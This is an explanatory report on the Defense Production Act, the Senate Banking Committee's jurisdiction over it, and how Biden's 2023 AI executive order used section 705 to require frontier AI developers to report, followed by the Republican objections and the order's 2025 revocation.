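# The Senate Banking Committee, the Defense Production Act and Biden's executive order on AI

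## What is the Defense Production Act, and why does the Senate Banking Committee oversee it?

The Defense Production Act (DPA, or "the Act") is a 1950 US law that lets the president direct, finance and survey private industry for national defense. Presidents have used it to expand missile production, order ventilators and speed up deliveries of infant formula. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 ("the order") used the Act in a new way, to require developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters (the linked machines on which such models train) to report to the government. Republicans objected that Congress had never meant the Act for this purpose. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but the Act remained law. In the Senate, the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs oversees the Act.

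### Seven titles, three of them still in force

When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, much of the executive branch's Second World War authority over industry had lapsed. The Truman administration wanted it back, and the Act became law on September 8. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a history for the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, traces the Act's model to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The 1942 law let the president obtain information, records and reports to enforce it, so the kind of power behind the reporting duty in Biden's order is older than the Act.

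The 1950 version went much further than today's. It let the president requisition property, ration consumer goods, cap wages and prices, force settlements in some labor disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let four of the seven titles lapse in 1953, which ended most of these powers. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Title I (Priorities and Allocations) lets the president give some orders priority over others. A company that receives a priority order must generally accept it and fill it ahead of other customers' work, and the Act shields the company from liability for complying. The Defense Department puts a priority rating in virtually every eligible contract, but Title I also has civilian uses. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used it for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. Levin (2025) gave this example to a House subcommittee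 in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*.

Title III (Expansion of Productive Capacity and Supply) lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. Except in emergencies, the president must determine before using purchases or subsidies that the product is essential to national defense, that industry cannot reasonably provide it in time, and that the aid is the most cost-effective practical remedy. Trump made such a determination for natural gas in April 2026. In October the Energy Department cited it when announcing $42 million toward a stalled pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

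Title VII (General Provisions) contains the Act's definitions, its expiry date and several other powers. One lets competing companies make agreements with each other and the government, and gives them a legal defense against antitrust suits. Shipping lines use it to plan how they would carry military cargo in a mobilization. Title VII also contains the provisions for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers of American firms, and section 705, the provision that lets the government demand information.

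### What section 705 allows

The Defense Production Act's section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* (50 U.S.C. 4555) entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The government can require written reports, order companies to keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony.

It can direct these demands at "any person", which the Act defines to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, and state and local governments. A company can receive them even if it has no government contract and makes nothing military.

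The power is limited by its purpose, since a demand has to be "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act and of the regulations and orders under it. Section 705 therefore supports the Act's other powers. For instance, officials can survey an industry to find out which shortages Title III money should fix. In the early 1950s, when the Act still authorized price controls, the Office of Price Stabilization gathered information under this section.

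In 2003 Congress added a sentence stating expressly that the power includes obtaining information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. The sentence could be read broadly, as letting the government study an industry without a particular order or subsidy in view, or narrowly, as an example of the purpose the section had already stated. The difference matters a good deal for a reporting duty like the one Biden imposed, which was not attached to a purchase.

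The president must also issue regulations ensuring that an inquiry begins only after a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose, and only if "no adequate and authoritative data are available" from a federal or other responsible agency. President Barack Obama delegated the power to conduct these inquiries to the secretary of commerce in a 2012 executive order. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it mainly for surveys that it calls industrial base assessments.

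The act gives some protection to the information companies report. If a company requests confidential treatment, or the president deems the information confidential, the government may not disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. That exception is broad in principle. An official who willfully discloses protected material faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to report.

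That penalty, which requires a criminal conviction, is a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. Until 1992 the maximum fine was $1,000. Even $10,000 is negligible for a firm that can afford to train a leading AI model, so the threat of prison and enforcement by the courts probably matter more. If someone defies a subpoena, the president can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

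### What counts as national defense

Every major power in the Act depends on a link to "national defense", which section 702 defines. The definition covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical-infrastructure aid to foreign countries, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

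Congress expanded this list over time. The 1950 definition covered the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies with a substantial role in defense. By 1992 it included energy production, stockpiling and space. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. One Senate bill in the current Congress would add housing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

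Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have used "an ever-expanding definition of national defense" to turn a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. This is weaker as a legal objection, because Congress itself did much of the expanding. For example, the law's text includes "energy production", so it can cover a gas pipeline, however remote that may look from the Korean War.

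AI is a harder case, because neither AI nor computing appears in the list. A president who wants to apply the Act to them has to rely on a broader entry, such as homeland security, critical infrastructure or "any directly related activity". Weeks before Biden signed the order, Neenan and Nicastro offered cybersecurity as an example of a subject that Congress could add to the definition to permit use of the Act "more explicitly". Their wording leaves open how much the existing terms already cover.

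### Why a banking committee has the Act

The Senate Banking Committee oversees the Defense Production Act because the 1950 bill covered prices, wages, rationing and credit as well as military supply. The practice in both chambers was to send each bill to a single committee, based on what most of the bill was about. This one therefore went to the House and Senate Committees on Banking and Currency rather than to Armed Services. The titles on prices and credit were gone three years later, but the two committees and their successors kept jurisdiction over the Act.

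Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* still assigns "Economic stabilization and defense production" to the Banking Committee, while giving the Armed Services Committee the "common defense" and the Defense Department. The Banking Committee's House counterpart, the Financial Services Committee, also lists "defense production" in its jurisdiction.

The Banking Committee's oversight of the Act is less odd for AI than for missiles, because Rule XXV also gives the committee jurisdiction over export controls. BIS administers those controls, including the ones on advanced chips, so Biden's order directed AI companies' reports to an agency that the committee already supervised. The committee is a weaker match for other uses of the Act. The Conference Board, a business research group, pointed out in 2025 that at least a dozen federal agencies now use the Act while only two committees have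 jurisdiction over it, and questioned whether Congress could keep track.

The Banking Committee can try to influence how the Act is used in several ways. It can hold hearings, as it did in February 2001 on the use of the Act in California's energy crisis. It can write bills that renew the Act, narrow its definitions or attach conditions to its powers. It considers the president's nominee to lead BIS, and senators can seek commitments from the nominee before a confirmation vote. Its members can also influence funding. Roll Call reported that Republicans on the two committees wrote a $1 billion appropriation for the Act into the budget law of July 2025.

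The Act also requires the executive branch to keep both committees informed, but the requirements differ between its parts. The committees receive an annual report on Title I from an interagency group, the Defense Production Act Committee. Under Title III, they must get written notice of the industrial shortfall the president intends to address. If purchases or subsidies for one shortfall will exceed $50 million in total, the committees must get 30 days' notice and Congress must authorize the spending by law, although the president can waive these requirements in an emergency. Section 705 has no similar requirement, so the government can demand information from an entire industry without first notifying the committees.

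The committee also cannot cancel an executive order. Under Senate rules it may "report by bill or otherwise", which means it sends proposals to the full Senate. To override an order by statute, both chambers must pass a bill and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to overcome a veto. A president can revoke an order with a signature, which is how Biden's ended. The Act's text once provided that the two chambers could terminate the Act, or any section of it, by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The 2009 reauthorization removed that provision.

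### The sunset clause

The committee has the most leverage when the Act is about to expire. Under Section 717, most of the Act's powers end on a set date unless Congress passes a law extending them. Opponents of an executive order usually need a new statute to stop it, but if the order relies on the Act and the expiration date is near, they can bargain over the terms of an extension or wait for the powers to lapse.

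Congress had renewed the Act 53 times by 2023, often for short periods. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* lists three extensions in 1990, which moved the expiration date from August 10 to September 30, then to October 5, and then to October 20. The Act then lapsed until August 1991, when Congress renewed it and backdated the renewal to cover the gap. The 2018 renewal set the expiration date at September 30, 2025. Congress has since moved that date several times, and the Act lapsed again in the fall of 2025.

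The Banking Committee has jurisdiction over the Act but does not fully control these renewals. Most have been standalone bills, but the 2018 extension was part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law that the Armed Services committees write. Congressional leaders can also put an extension in a stopgap spending bill. Either route lets the Act continue before the Banking Committee has settled what the Act should cover.

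Four sections have no expiry date:

- Section 104 bars wage and price controls under Title I unless Congress authorizes them, and limits the government's power to make private parties help produce chemical or biological weapons.
- Section 707 protects companies from liability for complying with orders under the Act.
- Section 708 authorizes the voluntary agreements between companies.
- Section 721 provides for the review of foreign takeovers.

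Section 705 is not on the list, so the power to demand information is also temporary, but it lasts while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Reading this literally, Neenan and Nicastro calculated that section 705 would last until September 30, 2027, since the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2025. It is less clear what officials could do with the power during those two years. A demand would still have to serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, and after a lapse there would be much less to administer: the four permanent sections, contracts the government had signed before the deadline, and any prosecutions for earlier violations.

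## What did Biden's order require AI developers to report, and how did it use the Act?

Biden signed the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on October 30, 2023, almost two years before the Act was due to expire. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, but Section 4.2(a) also applied to private companies. It gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring companies to provide information on a continuing basis, "in accordance with the Defense Production Act".

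### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, or had shown an intent to, had to report:

- any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such a model, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training;
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), and how the company protected them;
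- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behavior, and the steps the company had taken to meet safety objectives.

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until the guidance existed, companies were to report any tests they had run on whether a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, replicate or spread itself, or make it easier for non-state actors to develop or use biological weapons.

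The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, was useful across a wide range of contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. A model met this definition even if it had safeguards that stopped ordinary users from reaching the dangerous abilities. The definition is hard to apply in advance because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. The order therefore covered "potential" models and used computing power as the practical test.

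The reporting duty for computing clusters was shorter but applied to more kinds of owners. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. If a developer rented machines from a cloud company, the developer would report its training run and the cloud company would report the cluster.

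### The thresholds, with a worked example

The order told the secretary of commerce to define which models and computing clusters the reporting requirement covered, and to keep the definitions up to date. In the meantime, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also applied to any cluster that was housed in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second.

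A cluster running at exactly that speed would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Training never uses every chip fully, and at 40% of the maximum rate the run would take about 29 days. The cluster threshold thus covered facilities that could train a reportable model in about a month. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 chips if each performed 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023.

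The two thresholds did not always apply to the same projects. A cluster half as fast could train the same model in about 58 days at 40% use. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model. The biological threshold was so much lower that the example cluster would pass it in about 17 minutes at full rate. The biological threshold also fits poorly with the order's definition, since a model trained on genetic sequences is hardly useful across a wide range of contexts.

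The order's thresholds counted both integer and floating-point operations but didn't specify their numerical precision. Chips perform more operations per second when they work with less precise numbers, so the same hardware could fall above or below the cluster threshold depending on the precision its owner used for the count.

### Which duties rested on the Act

Section 4.2(a) cited the Defense Production Act as a whole, but the power it needed came from section 705, the information-gathering provision in Title VII. Lawfare contrasted this provision with Title I, the Act's "core compulsion power", which Biden did not use. Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to accept contracts, give the government priority or hand over models.

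BIS explained the connection to national defense most fully in September 2024, when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI to improve their products. Dual-use foundation models could improve these products further, and foreign governments were working to adopt such models. BIS therefore said the US government had to be ready to ensure that American models were available to defense manufacturers. To do so, the government needed to know how many companies were building these models, planned to build them, or owned the necessary hardware. Officials could then decide whether they needed to "stimulate development".

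BIS justified the questions about safety and security in a similar way. It argued that the military could not rely on a model in dangerous settings without knowing how its developer had tested it and protected it from attack. It also said adversaries might use such models to develop weapons, so officials needed to know about dangerous capabilities when deciding which defenses to invest in.

The first part of this reasoning fits the Act closely, because a count of producers could guide spending under Title III. The last part fits less well, because whether a model can copy itself has little to do with whether a defense contractor can buy it. Biden's order had also mentioned "the protection of critical infrastructure", which the Act's definition of national defense expressly covers. BIS left out the reference to critical infrastructure when it quoted the definition, and relied mostly on military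 examples.

The rest of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies and used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. In a letter to the speaker of the House, Biden tied these provisions to an emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

Under them, the Commerce Department was to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to report such customers and verify the identity of anyone who opened an account. The interim test was narrower than the one for American developers because it covered only models that both needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a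 cluster that met the thresholds above. Since these rules did not depend on the Defense Production Act, its expiry would not have affected them.

### Reports without permission

The order did not require developers to get a license or any other permission to train or release a model, and it set no waiting period or minimum score on a safety test. A company could report that its model had performed badly in red-teaming and release it the next day without violating section 4.2(a).

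Officials sometimes described the aim in stronger terms. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the AP in January 2024 that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". A report could help officials judge whether a system was safe, but the order gave them no new power to act on what they learned.

The order did not make clear whether companies had to conduct safety tests or only had to report the tests they did conduct, as Thomas Woodside pointed out, writing for CSET (2024), a security and technology research center at Georgetown University. The interim wording supports the second reading, since it refers to testing "that the company has conducted". The wording for the period after NIST's guidance is more ambiguous. Woodside wanted Congress to settle the question by law. Woodside also argued that an early warning is of little use if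 nobody can respond to it, so Congress should perhaps let the government halt the development or release of a dangerous model.

The information still had some value. Woodside noted that companies were probably running safety tests already, so reporting the results would take little extra work. If they were not running tests, he added, the government ought to know.

### The survey of January 2024

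BIS started with a survey, its usual tool under section 705. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford University, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

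Three days later the administration announced that it had used the Act to "compel" reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), listed the draft rule on foreign cloud customers as a separate action.

In October 2024 the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. It did not give the number of companies or their names. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had listed OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report, but that was a prediction made the week after Biden signed the order. The confidentiality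 rules in section 705 probably explain some of the missing detail.

In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is wide, given that BIS had surveyed the leading developers more than seven months earlier. BIS also said that the model threshold was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models then in use. The early reports must therefore have dealt largely with planned models, or with models below the threshold that companies reported anyway.

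### The rule BIS proposed in September 2024

The order required reports "on an ongoing basis", whereas a survey collects information once. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed adding a standing reporting duty to its industrial survey regulations. Anyone covered would have to email BIS each quarter, on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15, to report qualifying activities under way or planned for the next six months. The proposed rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and individuals located in the United States. It did not exempt universities or other nonprofits.

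After receiving a notice, BIS would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete submission and seven days to answer any follow-up questions, though it could request more time for these. A company that stopped qualifying would still have to confirm that it had nothing to report for seven quarters in a row.

BIS kept the main training threshold but changed most of the others:

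| | Biden's interim thresholds | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
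| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

"Without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds that chipmakers quote for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Either detail can change a cluster's total by a factor of two. The faster networking requirement would exclude some clusters. Dropping the single-site condition could include machines spread over several buildings.

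BIS's questions could go beyond the subjects in the order. BIS listed a fourth subject, "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. It attributed this subject to section 4.2(a), which contains only the three subjects above. The proposed text also let BIS ask about matters not on its list.

Quarterly reports would have given officials a good picture of the industry's plans, but officials could have missed a training run that a company started at short notice. In the worked example, a developer needed about 29 days to reach the training threshold. A company that decided on April 16 to start such a run in May could finish it before its next notice was due on July 15. The detailed answers would come even later, because the rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

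In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) stressed that the rule required only an email or two every few months. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if 15 had to report. Bullock considered it a more important change that the government could keep collecting information indefinitely and adapt its questions as AI developed. Earlier surveys under section 705 had mostly produced a single assessment of one industry. BIS carried out one on artificial intelligence in 1994.

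### The comments, and what happened to the rule

BIS accepted comments until October 11, 2024. The leading developers did not oppose mandatory reporting in principle. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. It also wanted BIS to use it solely to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", the purpose given in Biden's order. That restriction would have limited the flexibility that Bullock considered the rule's most significant feature.

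The companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, which may explain their mild response. Their main risk was probably a leak, because a file describing every leading developer's training plans, test results and security measures would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

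The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that BIS was abusing a Korean War law, and that the reporting requirements would burden developers and could stifle innovation and put proprietary information at risk. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wanted the rule to go further. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* called for broader quarterly reports to give BIS a more accurate picture of red-team results and safety practices. It also proposed a confidential channel for AI company employees and a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware. The employee channel would have addressed a weakness in the proposed rule, because BIS would have relied mainly on the companies' own accounts of their testing.

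Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. BIS had not adopted one when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, just over three months after the comment period closed. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the rule, and BIS does not appear to have published a final version or a formal withdrawal. In February 2026, an online tracker of federal rules still listed BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposed rule.

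## Why did Republicans object, and what did the January 2025 repeal change?

The leading AI companies mostly asked BIS for easier terms, but Republican officials and free-market think tanks denied that the Act gave Biden this power at all. They argued this in letters, interviews and congressional hearings from December 2023 onward.

### Production or supervision

The most common objection was that Biden was using the Act to supervise a technology, though Congress had passed it to increase production. Utah's attorney general, Sean Reyes, and 19 other Republican attorneys general raised this objection when they wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in February 2024. According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, they argued that a president may use the Act to order materials for military defense, but not to oversee how AI develops.

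The attorneys general also questioned the administration's motives. Shaw (2024), in the Fox News article *State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize control over tech*, quoted them as calling the required reports "merely a pretext" for finding out who was building AI models and pressing developers to adapt them to the administration's liking. They feared censorship in the name of fighting disinformation. None of the three subjects in section 4.2(a) was political content, but the worry had some basis in the text. The order's definition of red-teaming included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and BIS later proposed a rule that would have let it ask about matters not on its list.

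Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, testified at a House subcommittee hearing on March 21, 2024 (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). He said the Defense Production Act deals with threats to American industry's ability to supply what defense and disaster recovery need. He saw no such threat in AI because, he said, the United States led the world in it. Even if there were a threat, he added, section 4.2 of Biden's order would not increase the supply of AI and would only make companies produce sensitive documents for the government.

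These points would matter more if Biden had used Title III, under which the president must normally identify a shortfall before spending money. Section 705 has no such condition. Since 2003 it has expressly covered studies of what American industry can do for national defense, and officials may need a study to find out whether a shortfall exists.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memorandum by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues for the Institute for Law & AI, rejected the contrast between production and safety, arguing that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. It also cited a survey of the C-17 military transport plane's supply chain that BIS carried out under section 705 in 2018. The survey report devoted more than ten pages to manufacturers' spending on physical security and cybersecurity.

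The C-17 survey is a good precedent for asking AI developers how they protect their training runs and model weights, but a weaker one for requesting red-team results. BIS asked how well suppliers protected their work on the plane, whereas a red-team report describes what the product could do if misused.

Some critics were also mistaken about the Act's history. BIS had surveyed industries under section 705 for decades, and had published an assessment of information and communications supply chains only two years before the March hearing. At that hearing, Representative Tim Burchett asked whether anyone had used the Act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied, "Not that I am aware of," and Chilson knew of no earlier case either.

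### No emergency and no end date

Other Republicans treated the Act as an emergency law and argued that there was no emergency. In January 2024, Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* quoted Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota as saying, "There's not a national emergency" on AI. Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired the March hearing, said that the country was not at war. She argued that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had "no logical sunset".

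The Act's text contradicts the first half of this objection. Section 705 does not require an emergency, as Bullock and colleagues stressed, and Congress wrote the Act partly for peacetime. One provision lets the president act to keep critical components available for defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Mehra (2025), a critic of the order, quotes this line in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University.

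When President George H.W. Bush, a Republican, signed the 1992 renewal of the Act, he objected that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of American business owners and workers. Bullock and colleagues cited this statement as a sign that Biden's use of the section was unusual. The statement did not bind later presidents, however, and it has carried less weight since 2003, when Congress added the sentence on industry studies without limiting them to wartime.

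Mace's objection to the missing end date is stronger. Bullock and colleagues, who thought the legal objections weak overall, conceded that an indefinite reporting duty was unusual for section 705. The order did have an outer limit, because section 705 expires with most of the Act, after a two-year extension. But Congress has renewed the Act so often that this limit would not reassure anyone worried about permanent reporting.

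### Could reporting become approval?

Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said at a hearing in December 2023 that the order's broad scope "moves us into a permission based approval process", according to Axios. She also found Biden's use of the Act inconsistent, because he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production.

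Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that the administration saw the requirement as "really just an information gathering exercise", not an approval process. He was right about the text, since a company could report bad test results and still release its model. Some critics overstated the requirement. Section 4.2(a) required companies to report only the results of their own tests, but Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told Mace's subcommittee that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming".

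The fear is more plausible as a prediction about how officials might use the reports. Bullock and colleagues described how a president could try to use Title I to create a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work over developing dangerous models. They considered this unlikely and called it "unprecedentedly aggressive". No administration has used the power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War. Still, a government that wanted to do this would first need to know who was training large models and on what hardware.

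Chilson also warned that companies might keep their models small to stay below the reporting threshold. That seems unlikely, because BIS later estimated the paperwork at a few hundred hours a year, which is little compared with the effort of training a model above the threshold.

Representative William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, worried about the penalties. He asked whether a chief executive or board members could go to jail if their company did not report, and none of the witnesses could tell him. The U.S. Code applies the penalty to "any person" who willfully fails to do what section 705 or an order under it requires. That wording could cover an executive as well as the company, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the failure was willful.

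### Trade secrets

Mace also doubted that the Commerce Department could keep the reports safe. She noted that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. When she asked the four witnesses whether they trusted the department with such data, Thierer and Chilson said no, and Huddleston called for a wider discussion of cybersecurity. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats had invited, said yes.

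Mace cited another Brookings scholar, John Villasenor, who had warned that the reports would give a foreign government a list of targets for espionage or an attack on American computing centers. The warning applies especially to the reports on computing clusters, which had to include the clusters' locations.

The critics' best practical argument was probably that Section 705's penalty for officials who disclose confidential information does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. That risk was not a reason to think the order unlawful, because the government holds many secrets that would be valuable to an enemy.

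### Should Congress have acted instead?

Rounds, who did not question Biden's motives, told reporters in December 2023 that Republicans had the same goal but would "like to do this with legislation." The attorneys general accepted that AI might need rules but wanted them to come from Congress rather than "executive fiat". Chilson counted 28 AI bills under consideration and testified that the Defense Production Act did not let a president "skip ahead of Congress".

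Representative Gerry Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered that none of the 28 had become law or was likely to before that Congress ended. Congress had enacted only 31 laws so far, he said, and half of them named post offices. In his view, the president was obliged to act on an urgent subject when Congress would not. Timmons replied that slowness in Congress "does not give the President the right to legislate for us", though he agreed that Congress needed to act.

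Timmons had the stronger legal argument in this exchange, because a president does not gain powers when Congress fails to pass a bill. To defend the order, the administration therefore had to argue that Congress had already granted the power in the Act of 1950 and the amendment of 2003.

### Would the reporting duty have survived in court?

Mehra accepted that Biden had "plausibly derived" his authority from section 705, and that its language gives a president significant discretion. But Mehra read the phrase "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act to mean that officials may collect information only to help ensure that goods and services critical to national defense are available. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thought the reports would mainly help the government design future regulation.

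Part of this critique relies on the wrong text. Mehra quoted passages on discrimination, workers' jobs and the labeling of AI-generated content as evidence of the order's purpose, but these come from the order's opening statements, which introduced all of its sections, including many that did not rely on the Act. BIS gave a narrower explanation in September 2024, saying that the government needed to know whether defense manufacturers would have reliable American models to use.

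But defense manufacturers use nearly every important technology, so that explanation could also justify requiring reports from almost any industry. Mace asked the witnesses about this danger, and Chilson answered that the order offered "no limiting principle". The best available limit is in section 705 itself, which requires each inquiry to have a defined scope and purpose and to seek data the government does not already have.

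Mehra expected judges to be skeptical for two further reasons. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, which shows that courts do not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. Under the newer "major questions" doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress granted a power of great economic or political significance unless the law is clear.

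A challenge based on the doctrine might not have succeeded. Mehra acknowledged that courts had traditionally applied it to agency regulations and that there were no firm figures for the order's cost. BIS had estimated that its proposed rule would impose only a small burden, so a challenger would have had trouble arguing that the reporting duty was economically significant and would have had to rely on the political importance of AI.

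Bullock and colleagues called the public arguments against the order "legally dubious". They noted that the definition of national defense is broad and that a White House council had listed safe and secure AI among technologies potentially significant to national security. They found it hard to imagine a court ruling that a dangerous new technology's security flaws were irrelevant to the Act.

The two analyses are closer than they first appear. Mehra thought a president could lawfully make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if the order concentrated on foreign adversaries. The order would have to show a clear connection to defense capabilities, identify specific threats and tie its measures to tangible defense needs. Mehra took the first test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court decision about one of President Clinton's orders on federal procurement. A rewritten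 section 4.2(a) could probably have met all three tests while requiring much of the same information.

Based on its text and the precedents, the Defense Production Act probably allowed the government to survey who was building the largest models and what hardware and security they used. The permanent reporting system was more open to legal challenge, particularly its questions about dangerous abilities that had little bearing on military supply.

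No court appears to have ruled on these objections. As of July 2024, Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit, and Mehra was still discussing judicial review as a possibility in January 2025. The companies that had to report were best placed to sue, but they had largely accepted the requirement. After the order was revoked, a new lawsuit would have had nothing to block.

### Which critics sat on the Banking Committee?

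Sen. Mike Rounds is the only Banking Committee member who is clearly on record against Biden's use of the Act for AI. *Rounds Delivers Opening Remarks at Banking Hearing on AI*, a press release from his office, confirms that he belonged to the committee. He filled in for Tim Scott, the committee's senior Republican, at that hearing in September 2023 and urged financial regulators to let Congress act first. The Washington Times (2023) noted that Biden's staff were already preparing an executive action on AI.

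Rounds later applied the same principle to a Republican president. When Trump was planning an order against state AI laws in December 2025, Semafor's *AI regulation delays plague Congress* quoted Rounds as saying, "We should do it at the congressional level."

Scott, who became chairman in 2025, was much less specific. At a hearing on the Act in May 2025, he wanted to keep it "tightly tailored to the purposes for which it was created", according to a transcript on Dailymotion. That fits the Republican objection, but his opening statement did not mention AI or Biden's order. His opening remarks at the committee's AI hearing in June 2026, reproduced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026), did not mention the Act.

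The louder critics, Mace and McMorris Rodgers, led House panels without jurisdiction over the Act. Democrat Ayanna Pressley, who sat on both Mace's subcommittee and the House Financial Services Committee, which did have jurisdiction, called the charge of overreach "absurd".

### What the repeal changed

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, which also revoked many of Biden's other actions. The revocation ended the instruction that the Commerce Department require ongoing reports from AI developers and owners of computing clusters.

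The repeal did not change section 705. The U.S. Code, in a version from April 2026, lists no amendments to the section after 2003. The Commerce Department's general authority to conduct surveys came from a separate order that Obama signed in 2012. The department could therefore have sent AI companies another survey after the repeal without a new order from the president, as long as the Act was in force.

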